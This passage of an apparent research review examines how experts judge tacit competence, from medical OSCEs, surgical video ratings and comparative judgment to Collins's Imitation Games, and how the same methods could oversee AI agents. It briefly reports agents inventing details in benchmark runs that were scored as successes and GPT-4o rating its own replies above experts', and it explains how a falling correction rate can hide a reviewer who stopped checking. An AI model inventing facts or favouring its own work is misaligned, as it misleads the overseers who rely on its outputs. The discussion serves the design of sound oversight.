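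About 90 people with no experience of tutoring maths read each version and then replied to other children's mistakes. On a ten-point scale, those who read the steps from the conversations came half a point closer to the experts' scores than those who read the framework from the interviews. Most of the improvement was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant.

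This is weaker evidence than the title suggests. The interview framework mostly lists options, such as "Provide a hint" and "Encourage the student", without advice on when to choose each one. The steps extracted from the conversations include an explicit instruction to acknowledge the child's effort, and about 60% of the replies by novices who read the steps opened with a phrase like "Great job". A tutor could easily have put that advice into words if asked. GPT-4o also scored the replies. Eight experienced tutors broadly agreed with its rankings, but it rated its own replies, written with the extracted steps, above those of the experts whose behaviour it had analysed. Either GPT-4o was already a better tutor than the experts, or the scores missed some of what made the experts good. The study did not test whether children learned more.

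*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extracts criteria from people's choices between two chatbot responses. For each pair, a language model proposes criteria that would explain the choice. If a judge using those criteria picks the wrong response, the model revises them. The method then discards criteria that overlap. From only 70 pairs, it produced a rubric with which a small model judge picked the better response 80.9% of the time on RewardBench2, a test of such judgments. A similar model trained on 26 million pairs scored 78.2%.

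A small judge given written criteria can thus match a trained model, at least on a test that covers factual and safety questions as well as taste. But the small judge already scored about 74% without the rubric, so most of its ability came from its earlier training. The two models had also learned from different data, whereas Spangher and colleagues compared predictors of the same verdicts.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) describes a way to add criteria during a model's training by comparing its responses and looking for differences that the rubric missed. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over human-written rubrics. Such methods can find criteria that nobody had thought to write down. But they have not been shown to close the articulability gap, which is what remained after Spangher and colleagues used similar methods to find their criteria.

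Verdicts alone may also be a poor source of exceptions to rules. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, suggest asking practitioners for a case where following a rule went wrong, then finding what had changed. For example, a company might tell its agents to show empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. A practitioner might recall a customer who became angrier because she wanted to know the amount of her refund. The missing criterion is what the customer needs, and if the agent can't tell, it can ask her or pass the case to a colleague. Li and Zhao have not yet measured how many missing criteria their method finds.

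## How professions examine competence without a formula

Medical schools must decide each year which students may treat patients, even though no one has put every criterion of good doctoring into words. They and other examiners use several methods that rely on an expert's judgment without requiring the expert to explain it. Researchers have tested some of these methods against patients' later outcomes.

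### Checklists and global ratings

Many medical schools hold an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. *Development of a dynamic clinical assessment for finals* describes a typical one, in which candidates rotate through about ten short stations and all face the same tasks. A candidate may interview an actor playing a patient at one station and stitch a wound on a model at another.

The examiner at a station may use a checklist to tick off the steps the candidate took, such as asking about allergies. An experienced examiner may instead give a *global rating*, an overall judgment of quality not calculated from ticks. Some global scales ask for a few broad judgments, such as how well the candidate handled the instruments.

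Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared the two methods in an examination for 53 surgical residents with one to six years of training. The residents performed simulated operations at eight stations, and two surgeons marked them at each. One filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while the other gave only a global rating.

The researchers measured reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 when candidates who do well at one station also do well at the others. It was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.89 for the global ratings that followed a checklist, and 0.85 for the global ratings alone. Checklist scores accounted for 58% of the variation in the residents' level of training, and adding the same surgeons' global ratings raised this to 71%. The researchers concluded that filling in a checklist first did not make a surgeon's global ratings more reliable or valid.

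Later evidence is more favourable to checklists. *A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 45 studies with 1,819 trainees, mostly doctors performing technical tasks on simulators.

| Reliability | Checklists | Global ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Between examiners judging the same performance | 0.81 | 0.78 |
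| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Between items on the same form | 0.66 | 0.92 |

Examiners agreed with each other about equally well whether they used checklists or global ratings. Global ratings were more consistent between stations, but this may be partly because nearly all the studies used the same global form at every station and a different checklist for each. Scores from the two methods had a correlation of 0.76, but in 39 of the 45 studies the same person filled in both forms, so one score may have influenced the other.

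### Why experienced doctors can lose marks

The best-known evidence against checklists is *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges et al., 1999). In the study, 14 medical students, 14 family practice residents and 14 experienced family doctors each interviewed two actors playing psychiatric patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings but the worst checklist scores.

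Suppose a patient complains of tiredness, and a checklist gives one point for each of 20 questions asked. A student works through a memorised list and asks 16 of them. An experienced doctor notices that the patient is wearing a thick jumper on a warm day, suspects an underactive thyroid and asks 7 questions that would support or rule out that diagnosis. The student scores higher, although the doctor needed less of the patient's time. A checklist like this rewards thoroughness, which takes an AI agent almost no effort. An agent could ask all 20 questions every time without knowing which answers mattered.

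But the family doctors did not diagnose the patients significantly more accurately than the students. Their expertise showed up only in the examiners' global ratings, which may have reflected a confident manner. Some experienced doctors may also have fallen into the habit of skipping questions they should have asked.

To find out what the experts were doing differently, Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues then filmed groups of the same sizes and classified everything the participants said to the patients (*The challenge of creating new OSCE measures*, 2002). Questions made up 76% of the students' remarks and 67% of the experts'. The experts' interviews seemed to have a characteristic pattern, but only the use of summary statements differed significantly between the groups. The researchers called the patterns "subtle and not amenable to counting and classification". With 14 people in each group,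 the study could easily have missed a real difference, so it doesn't prove that the pattern can't be described.

Wood and Pugh (2019) doubted that two psychiatric interviews could support a general rule about checklists. They examined 27 stations in examinations for internal medicine residents in their first four years. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with training at 13 stations, and ratings alone rose at only one. Checklists can therefore track progress through training, at least in internal medicine. But the study did not include doctors with decades of experience, who are the most likely to take shortcuts that work.

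### Surgeons who rate surgeons

A global rating is more convincing if it predicts something that the raters could not see. *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 20 surgeons in Michigan. Each submitted one video of themselves performing a laparoscopic gastric bypass, a keyhole operation for weight loss. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose operation they were watching, rated each video for several aspects of technical skill on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8.

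The researchers compared these ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for how risky each patient's operation was.

| Outcome | Bottom quarter of surgeons | Top quarter of surgeons |
|---|---|---|
| Complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Further operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions to hospital | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

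Out of every 1,000 patients, about 145 would have complications with surgeons in the lowest-rated quarter, compared with 52 in the highest-rated quarter. Ratings of one video per surgeon separated the groups remarkably well, especially since the surgeons picked the videos themselves. But each quarter contains only five surgeons, and the study can't show that skill alone caused the difference. The top surgeons might also have had better support staff, for example.

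The ratings did not predict weight loss. *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery* reports that after a year, patients of the best-rated surgeons had lost 67% of their excess weight and patients of the worst-rated surgeons had lost 69%. Technical skill seems to matter more for avoiding early complications than for keeping weight off, which also depends on what patients do at home.

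A similar study of kidney operations shows how hard it can be to choose an outcome to judge surgeons by. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* (Wang, Wilder and colleagues, 2024) found that higher-rated surgeons less often left cancer at the edge of the tissue they removed. But they more often clamped the kidney's blood supply for over 30 minutes, which is normally undesirable. The researchers suggest that colleagues may refer the hardest cases to the best surgeons. A hospital that judged surgeons by clamp time alone might penalise the best ones for accepting those patients.

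### Choosing the better of two

Examiners often find it easier to decide which of two essays is better than to give either one a mark. *Comparative judgment* uses only such choices. Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, explain how to turn many of them into a scale. The judges receive a short question, such as "Which is the better writing?", and no rubric. They see many pairs, and a statistical model known as the Bradley-Terry model then gives each piece a score. If pieces A and B have scores a and b, the probability that a judge prefers A is

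P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the further apart the scores are, the more predictable the choice.

Suppose bankers compare three client presentations in pairs, judging each pair 15 times. They prefer A to B 10 times, B to C 10 times and A to C 12 times. A beat B by 10 to 5, so the odds are 2 to 1, which corresponds to a gap of 0.69 between their scores because e^0.69 is about 2. B leads C by the same amount. Only the gaps matter, so B can have a score of 0, which gives A 0.69 and C −0.69. The gap between A and C is then 1.39, and the formula predicts that A will win 80% of the time, or 12 times out of 15, which matches the actual result.

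Real choices rarely fit this neatly, so software estimates the scores that make the observed choices most probable. If A had beaten C only 5 times in 15, no set of scores would fit well. One reason might be that the bankers were judging different things, such as clear argument in one pair and attractive charts in another. The model assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale, and an overseer should check this before trusting the ranking.

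The standard error of a piece's score is 1/√(sum of p(1 − p)), where p is the piece's chance of winning each comparison. For A, the sum is 15 × 2/3 × 1/3 plus 15 × 0.8 × 0.2, or about 5.7, which gives a standard error of 0.42. A's lead of 0.69 over B could therefore be luck. Comparisons between closely matched pieces reduce the standard error most, because p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half. Halving the standard error takes about four times as many comparisons.

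Judges don't need to compare every pair. A hundred essays make 4,950 pairs, but Jones and Davies give about 1,000 comparisons as a common guideline. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 comparative judgement datasets from several disciplines and found that ten comparisons per piece are generally enough.

Scales produced by comparative judgement are usually reliable. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) cites an overview of 16 exercises with reliabilities from 0.73 to 0.99, higher than rubrics typically achieve for essays. One reason is that a harsh judge and a lenient judge can agree about which essay is better. Another is that several judges see each piece, so one person's inconsistency has less effect. But the usual measure can overstate reliability, especially when software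 picks the pairs based on earlier choices. Kinnear and colleagues recommend requiring 0.8 on this measure instead of the customary 0.7.

Comparing pieces of work can take longer than marking them. Kelly and colleagues report an exercise with pupils' writing in which the faster half of the judges took 3 minutes 15 seconds per comparison, while marking a script in detail would have taken 15 to 20 minutes. At that speed, 1,000 comparisons of 100 scripts would take 54 hours, while marking each script once would take 25 to 33. The difference was proportionally greater for short reports of experiments, which took 33 seconds to compare and 51 seconds to mark. For 100 reports, 1,000 comparisons would take about nine hours, while marking each report once would take about an hour and a half.

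Some advocates consider comparative judgment inherently valid because experts' agreement about quality is the best available evidence of quality. Kelly and colleagues reject this argument. They point out that the psychologist Donald Laming, whom advocates often cite, thought people were better at comparing than at absolute judgments but not good at either. Experts can also agree because they share a bias.

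Developers already use pairwise choices to grade AI systems. The main drawback for an overseer is that the scores are relative, so the best of a hundred bad presentations still scores high. The bank could mix in presentations its bankers had already accepted or rejected for clients, and see where the agent's work ranks among them.

### Deciding how much supervision to remove

Hospitals also have to decide what a trainee may do alone. Under *entrustment*, which the Dutch medical educator Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005, a supervisor decides how much supervision a trainee still needs for a particular task. The same trainee might admit patients with chest pain alone but still need someone in the room for a lumbar puncture. The supervisor has to judge whether it is safe to leave the trainee alone with the task, but doesn't have to score the trainee.

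Tara Kennedy and colleagues (2008) studied how supervisors make this decision on hospital wards and in emergency departments. Besides knowledge and skill, supervisors considered whether trainees knew their own limits, were conscientious and told the truth. A trainee of modest ability who calls for help in time may be safer alone than a highly skilled one who doesn't. Supervisors double-checked some of the trainees' findings, but they also relied on how well trainees presented a case. A fluent presentation, like neat tables, is weaker evidence of competence from an agent than from a trainee.

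*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes a similar scheme for AI agents. An agent starts by observing an expert's work and gains autonomy one skill at a time. The table shows roughly how these steps compare with a trainee doctor's.

| Supervision | Trainee doctor | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| No independent action | Watches | Studies the expert's work and produces nothing |
| Someone checks before anything takes effect | Treats a patient with the supervisor in the room | Writes practice drafts, and later drafts that a person must approve |
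| Someone is available if needed | Treats a patient while the supervisor is on call | Carries out the task under monitoring, and a person handles exceptions |
| None | Works alone and may supervise others | No equivalent, because monitoring continues |

Promotion depends mainly on the *correction rate*, the share of the agent's outputs that a person had to correct. Beyond the initial move from watching to practice drafts, an agent moves up only under these conditions:

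1. Its correction rate is lower than it was three batches of work earlier.
2. The rate is also below a fixed limit.
3. If the organisation has a validated way of scoring quality, enough of the outputs reach the required score.
4. A person authorises the promotion.

If quality drops or the work becomes too unfamiliar, the system demotes the agent without waiting for a person. Read literally, the first condition for promotion would permanently exclude an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its correction rate could not fall below zero.

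Weber and Taneja warn that a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer has stopped checking carefully. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 20% of its letters, and at first the reviewer catches them all, so the correction rate is 20%. Six months later the agent is no better, but the reviewer skims the letters and catches only a quarter of the mistakes. The correction rate has fallen to 5%, so the agent appears ready to work alone.

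One recommended way to estimate how many mistakes a reviewer misses is a "seeded check", in which the organisation slips in some letters with known mistakes and counts how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 5 out of 20 and finds mistakes in 5% of the agent's own letters, the real error rate is probably closer to 5%/0.25, or 20%, provided the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the agent's. A wrong date is easy to plant, but to test a tacit standard the organisation would need letters that several experts had independently rejected.

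Little evidence supports the proposal so far. Weber and Taneja's pilot, which used 40 to 60 prompts per condition and a model judge, tested ways of improving the agent's answers but not whether the promotion rule identifies agents that can safely work alone.

### Halo effects, favouritism and omissions

Global ratings are prone to the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920 after finding that army officers who rated a man highly for one quality tended to rate him highly for unrelated ones too. This effect might account for some of the 0.92 reliability between items on global forms in Ilgen and colleagues' review. In *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, examiners' overall scores for 144 residents correlated 0.85 with their scores on a nine-item competency scale but only 0.19 with the checklist. Perhaps the overall score and the competency scale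 both measured real competence and the checklist didn't, but an examiner who had formed a good impression of a resident might also have marked every item on the scale generously.

The halo effect alone can't explain Birkmeyer and colleagues' results, because the raters' impressions predicted complications they knew nothing about. The effect may be a bigger problem with agents because their writing is so polished. One remedy is to have some people judge the writing and others judge the figures.

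Experts may also favour people like themselves. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching* (2012), Lauren Rivera interviewed 120 people involved in hiring at investment banks, law firms and consultancies. More than half ranked cultural fit as the most important criterion in job interviews, and they often judged it by shared hobbies and experiences. The Michigan study partly guarded against this bias by hiding the surgeons' identities, but raters could still prefer the techniques used where they trained. Model judges may have a similar bias. In the study by Cho and colleagues, GPT-4o scored its own tutoring replies above those of experts.

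A checklist gives examiners less room for such preferences, though the people who write it can build in their own. *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations* notes that doctors who write checklists often disagree about what to include and how much each item should count. Checklists also give more specific feedback. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of heart scans by 45 physicians, a checklist that graded each item on five points was more reliable than the global rating and showed which parts of the scan had gone wrong.

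Checklists are most useful for catching omissions, which an expert watching a fluent performance can easily overlook. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced a 19-item safety checklist for operating teams at eight hospitals around the world. Deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients, and major complications from 11% to 7%. However, when 101 hospitals in Ontario adopted such checklists, Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths or complications. The hospitals reported that their teams almost always completed the checklist, but a team can tick "confirmed the patient's identity" without confirming it.

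An examination scored by adding up ticks on a checklist can hide a serious omission. A candidate who takes 19 of 20 steps may score 95% even if the missing step was checking for an allergy to the drug they then prescribe. Examiners can make such a step compulsory and use a global rating for the rest. An overseer could do the same with an agent by failing any client presentation that contains an invented figure, even if bankers rate it highly.

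### From a few cases to the rest of the job

A doctor will treat thousands of patients, but an examiner sees the candidate with only about ten. This works as far as a candidate who does well in one case tends to do well in others. If r is the average correlation between scores at two stations, an examination with k stations has a reliability of about

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The checklists in Regehr and colleagues' study reached a reliability of 0.79 with eight stations, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.32 between stations. So even among surgeons in training, scores at one station predicted scores at another fairly weakly. If an agent's scores correlated only 0.1 between tasks, eight tasks would give a reliability of 0.47, and it would take about 34 tasks to reach 0.79.

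Human skill doesn't always carry over between similar tasks either. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared ratings of 20 surgeons' gastric bypass videos with the same surgeons' results in sleeve gastrectomy, another weight-loss operation. Complication rates after the sleeve operation were 5.7% for the top-rated quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. The sleeve operation is easier, so skill may have mattered less. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) found that even ratings of sleeve videos did not predict overall complications, though higher-rated surgeons' patients had less bleeding and fewer further operations. For 17 surgeons in Illinois, however, ratings of one colon operation were associated with complication rates across all the procedures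 they performed.

The problem is likely to be worse with agents, because they don't acquire skills in the fairly predictable order that people do. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly copy a column of figures correctly, but an examiner can't assume this of an agent. Professional examinations also leave out whatever nearly all human candidates can be trusted to do. For example, an OSCE has no station to check whether candidates invent a patient's answers, yet Cao and colleagues found invented details in customer-service runs that a benchmark had counted as successes.

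A bank that wants to examine an agent should start from the tasks the agent will do and include some that no competent banker would fail. It can have the agent attempt hundreds of tasks cheaply, but paying experts to judge the results will cost much more. The bank will also need to repeat at least part of the examination whenever the developer replaces the underlying model, because the new model may fail tasks the old one passed.

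## Imitation Games and the difference between talking and doing

Senior bankers could spend an hour asking an agent how it would prepare a client presentation and see whether it talks like a colleague. This would take much less effort than testing it on a set of real tasks. Harry Collins has spent decades studying what such a conversation can establish, partly by testing whether physicists could tell that he was not one of them.

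### Fluency without the ability to do the work

*Contributory expertise* is the ability to do the work of a field. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the field's language, which people acquire by talking with its practitioners. Practitioners normally have both, but someone who spends long enough with them can become fluent without learning to do the work. Collins did so among the physicists who search for gravitational waves (faint ripples in space and time), whose conferences and workshops he attended for about ten years from the mid-1990s. In *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) recalls that he could discuss the science with them over dinner but could not do a calculation, help build the apparatus or contribute to a paper.

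This kind of fluency takes more than learning jargon. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) reproduces an argument from 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project building 4-kilometre detectors. Barish said that a 40-metre prototype had already brought the noise down to nearly the level LIGO needed, and that the extra length would make up the difference. The large detectors would depend on "power recycling", a way of getting more light into the detector, and Collins asked whether the prototype had used it. It had not. Barish agreed that the change could add new noise, though he considered such noise tedious rather than fundamental. Collins had borrowed the point from a dissenting LIGO scientist. It exposed a real gap in Barish's argument, but Collins could not have calculated how much the gap mattered.

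Many people who oversee skilled work are in a similar position. A scientist who reviews a grant proposal may never have used the proposed technique, and the manager of a large technical project can't do every engineer's job. They have to rely on reading the work, questioning the people who did it, and knowing what others in the field would say. Collins and Evans think peer review would be impossible without interactional expertise.

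In their view, a group's language carries much of its practical understanding. There would be no tennis talk if nobody played tennis, but one person can learn to talk about tennis as players do without holding a racket. They propose that someone with enough exposure to practitioners' talk could match a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They call this a "bold conjecture". It is hard to test because researchers would have to show that the person had learned from talk alone.

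In *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise* (2014), Goddiksen finds the distinction fruitful but says Collins and Evans use it vaguely and inconsistently. In *Spot the physicist*, a Physics World review of one of their books, a physicist disputes their claims about peer review. He argues that a physicist from another field would referee a gravitational-wave paper better than a sociologist fluent in the field's language, because experience with mathematics, instruments and data carries over.

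### How the game works

Alan Turing based his famous test of machine intelligence on a parlour game in which a man pretends to be a woman and a judge tries to catch him out with written questions. Collins and his colleagues went back to a version with only human players and used it to test for interactional expertise. Collins, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *The Imitation Game and the Nature of Mixed Methods*, describe four roles:

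- The *Interrogator* belongs to the group under study and makes up questions that only its members should be able to answer well.
- The *Non-Pretender* belongs to the same group and answers honestly.
- The *Pretender* belongs to another group and tries to answer as a member would.
- The *Judge*, also a member, compares the two sets of answers and decides who is who.

In the simplest game, one person is both Interrogator and Judge. They type a question, receive two unsigned answers, guess which came from the Pretender, and note how sure they are and why. They typically ask six to eight questions in about an hour and then give a final verdict. In large studies, around 200 Pretenders answer stored questions online, and software pairs each Pretender's answers with those of a Non-Pretender. About 50 new Judges then assess eight of these dialogues each, so every dialogue gets two verdicts.

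In an Imitation Game, the researchers don't need to know what makes an answer convincing, because members of the group write the questions and judge the answers. An overseer could therefore use the game to test for a standard that nobody has put into a rubric.

The result is a *pass rate*:

pass rate = 1 − (right guesses − wrong guesses) / all guesses

"All guesses" includes "don't know" answers. If 40 Judges produce 22 right guesses, 12 wrong ones and 6 "don't knows", the pass rate is 1 − (22 − 12)/40, or 75%. The pass rate is 0% if every Judge is right, and 100% if right and wrong guesses are equally common, as you would expect if the Judges tossed coins. In the example, the Pretenders fooled 12 of the 40 Judges, so a pass rate of 75% doesn't mean that they fooled three-quarters of them.

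### Physicists, blind players and street crossings

In Collins's own test, a gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, and Collins and another physicist answered them. Nine other physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was Collins's. Seven could not tell which, and two picked Collins as the physicist. The formula gives 1 − (0 − 2)/9, or 122%, because the only two Judges who chose were wrong.

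In a study with blind and sighted people, blind players passed as sighted at a rate of 86%, while sighted players passed as blind at a rate of 13%. If no judge answered "don't know", those rates mean the judges were right about 57% of the time in the first case and 93% in the second. Collins and colleagues attribute the difference to exposure, since blind people hear sighted people talk all their lives but the reverse is rarely true.

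Earlier trials fit this explanation. Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008) quotes the researchers as saying that Judges could not distinguish colour-blind players from people with normal colour vision. Colour-blind people grow up with the language of people who see colour normally. The team ran similar games on perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison. Most people seldom hear those who have perfect pitch discuss it, and players without it were easier to detect.

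Collins took a second physics test in 2015, after several years of less contact with the field. This test had eight questions and more kinds of respondents than the first. Markers scored each answer from 1 to 4, so totals could range from 8 to 32.

| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
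| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the other physicists. This counts somewhat against the *Physics World* reviewer's view, although answering questions is not the same as refereeing a paper. The social scientists in the last column gave everyone about the same mark. A bank would therefore learn little from having its recruitment staff interview an agent about finance, however good the questions were.

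The test also revealed a mistake by Collins. One question was why a future detector should be built underground. Collins was sure that he was right and the physicists were wrong, but after many enquiries he found that he was about ten years out of date. He had been thinking of changes in air density caused by wind, but physicists had since decided that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more. He concluded that interactional expertise fades without constant contact.

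*The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) changed the rules and got different results. Eight blind and eight sighted people thought aloud about crossing a busy junction, once honestly and once while pretending to belong to the other group. One blind participant described waving a hand forward before stepping off the kerb with a guide dog, so that turning drivers would notice. A sighted participant pretending to be blind mentioned listening to the traffic and waiting for the crossing to beep, which most people could have guessed.

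The judges were 46 blind people, 136 sighted people with little contact with blind people, and 39 sighted mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around. They read or listened to one account at a time and decided whether it was genuine. The researchers measured their sensitivity, or d′, which is 0 for guessing and rises as a judge gets better at telling genuine accounts from fake ones.

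| Judges | Spotting sighted people who pretended to be blind | Spotting blind people who pretended to be sighted |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

A sensitivity of 0.94 corresponds to about 67% correct answers here, and 0.44 to about 58%. The specialists fell in between, but they were not significantly better than other sighted people, even though half of them had at least 13 years of experience. They may have spent those years teaching blind people more than listening to them. The difference narrowly missed significance, though, so a larger study might well find that the specialists have an advantage.

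Sighted judges did better than chance at spotting blind pretenders, which Arsal and colleagues had not expected after the 86% pass rate. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a sensitivity of 0.67 means about 63% correct answers, compared with about 57% in the original game. The blind judges' results changed much more, from about 93% correct to 67%. In the original game they could choose their own questions, follow up a suspicious answer and compare two answers side by side, but here they had only one account and could not ask questions. A judge could also have done fairly well without assessing the speaker's knowledge, by trusting the longer accounts, because blind speakers' honest accounts averaged 338 words and sighted pretenders' averaged 184.

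The sociologist Rik Wehrens has questioned whether these games only measure understanding the players already have. He proposed a "generative" reading, which pays more attention to what the experiment itself produces. Collins and Evans liked his empirical work but criticised how he framed the argument, and Wehrens replied in *The Imitation Game* (2019) that they had mostly misread him. The street-crossing study partly supports his concern, since the blind judges' success seems to have depended heavily on the rules. An overseer who reports that an agent "passed" should therefore say who asked the questions and whether they could follow up.

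### Questions and tasks that expose a fluent talker

The organisers of Collins's first game removed much of what would have exposed him, so that the game would be a fair test of talk. They banned mathematical questions, avoided personal ones, such as who had supervised his PhD, and edited out signs of his writing style. Collins and Evans defended the ban on mathematics by arguing that physicists don't do much of it in meetings or when refereeing papers. The *Physics World* reviewer put this to an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who told him that mathematics was central to his work.

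Like Collins, an agent that answers an expert's questions well has shown that it can talk about the work, but it may still be unable to do it. The simplest way to find out more is to test it on the parts of the job that the game leaves out. If the job includes calculations, the agent should have to do some on data it has not seen.

Failing an interview doesn't prove incompetence either. AlphaGo could not have discussed Go with anyone, and it beat one of the world's best players.

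An overseer can also quickly test an agent by asking it to apply something it has just explained. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth, but then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, GPT-4o recognised that the word didn't rhyme. A person who could explain the scheme that well would rarely make this mistake, so an explanation is better evidence of understanding in people than in models. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may handle rhymes easily, but an overseer can run the same check on any concept that matters to the job.

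When an agent can state a rule but does not follow it, the right response depends on why. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses this gap in models that correctly answer questions about other people's beliefs but fail to act accordingly. It gives three possible explanations: the model lacks the ability, has it but doesn't use it unprompted, or represents the relevant facts without connecting them to its choice of action.

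A bank could partly distinguish these cases. Suppose an agent says in an interview that the revenue figures in two tables should agree, but produces a presentation in which they don't. The bank could run the task again with a reminder to compare the tables. If the error disappears, a standing instruction or an automatic check may be enough. If the error remains, the agent's correct answer did not predict how it would do the work, and the bank should not rely on similar answers about other rules.

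Some of the most revealing tasks contain a mistake that only a practitioner would notice. In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) told a panel of models that LIGO had detected a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10, and asked them to write up the discovery for a physics journal. Only one or two models noticed that neutron stars can't exceed about 2.5 solar masses. None noticed that LIGO could not have detected such a heavy system. In standard theory, the waves from two such objects spiralling inwards reach a maximum frequency of about 4,400 hertz divided by their total mass in solar masses, which is about 4 hertz in this case. LIGO's detectors pick up very little below 10 hertz.

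This result is ambiguous in the same way as the bank's presentation. The models had instructions to write a paper, not to check the claim, and some might have found the problem if asked directly. But a competent physicist would have objected without being asked, and an overseer usually wants an agent to do the same. The drawback is that an expert has to invent each trap and keep inventing new ones, because a published trap can end up in a model's training data.

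### How specialists decide what to ignore

Collins thinks that knowing whom to take seriously is especially hard to learn from outside a field. Gravitational-wave physicists relied on this judgment when they ignored a professor's well-written paper arguing that their detectors could not detect the waves. Collins and Thorne list eight reasons for ignoring it. Seven came from the physicists, including the author's thin record and the paper's style. Collins added the eighth, that the physicists' training had already taught them where to direct their attention.

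In 1996, Joseph Weber published evidence that some of his gravitational-wave signals coincided with bursts of gamma rays. Weber was a pioneer of the field, but his early claims to have detected the waves had lost credibility. An outsider might have thought the new result could win a Nobel Prize. The sociologist Harry Collins asked around and found that nobody else had read the paper. In 2015 he and his colleagues found that it could still pass the automated screening of the preprint server arXiv. The physicists had judged the paper by Weber's reputation, which an outsider could not learn from the text.

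Collins and Thorne think that specialists learn whom to trust mostly in closed conversations that language models don't have access to, so models can reproduce the specialists' verdicts only after someone has written them down. Judging ideas by how much attention they get in the literature would be a poor substitute, because it would also dismiss most radical new ideas. The physicists kept this risk in mind, and one mentioned missing "an unknown Einstein".

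But an agent with a search tool could check several of the eight reasons, for example by looking up the author's publications and who cites the journal. It might reach the right verdict this way, though more slowly than a physicist who recognises the type. Collins and Thorne asked physicists about the paper but did not give it to any models, so their main example shows how specialists decide but not whether a model would decide differently.

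Collins's theory also implies that a model could learn these judgments from the right conversations. He has long held that computers fall short of human intelligence because nobody can socialise them, not because they lack bodies. He learned gravitational-wave physics largely by talking with physicists in the field. Collins and Thorne accept that a model might one day join a group of specialists and learn the way Collins did, though like him it would still lack a general training in physics. They worry more about models learning from uncontrolled conversations, without the boundaries that scientists maintain around expert groups.

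*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. His definition requires only that rules represented implicitly inside a system cause its behaviour, so it is less demanding than Collins's, which requires membership of a group. Cho and colleagues also had a model analyse tutoring conversations and extract useful advice that the tutors had never put into words. The main obstacle for the physicists' verdicts may therefore be access.

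### Fluent answers from altered models

Collins, Grote and their colleagues also deliberately gave a model bad judgment about which sources to rely on. Two physicists on the team chose papers from viXra, a server for unorthodox work. Ten were about gravitational waves and ten were about the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism. The team uploaded each set to a customised version of ChatGPT 5.1, with instructions to treat the papers as authoritative and not to compare them with mainstream physics or cite them.

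The physicists then asked the standard model and the altered ones five questions about the constant and six about gravitational waves, and marked the answers out of ten. The standard model scored between 6 and 10 on every question, and the altered models scored between 0 and 2. One question was whether the constant could be derived from the best way of packing objects together. The standard model answered that such attempts had no theoretical basis, and the two physicists gave it 7 and 8. The altered model explained how the constant arises from packing spheres, and both physicists gave it 0.

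The authors who were not physicists say they could not have told the good answers from the bad without the physicists' help. This agrees with the 2015 game, in which social scientists gave everyone about the same mark, but it is only their own account. A formal test would have asked other people to choose between the answers without knowing which model had written them.

The altered models were following instructions to ignore mainstream physics, and the standard model gave largely correct answers without any help, so the experiment doesn't show that models can't distinguish mainstream physics from the fringe. The result matters more for an agent that works from a company's own documents. If some of them are unreliable, the agent may repeat them as fluently as good ones, and a manager who knows only how experts sound would have no reason to object.

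### Newer models and unfamiliar problems

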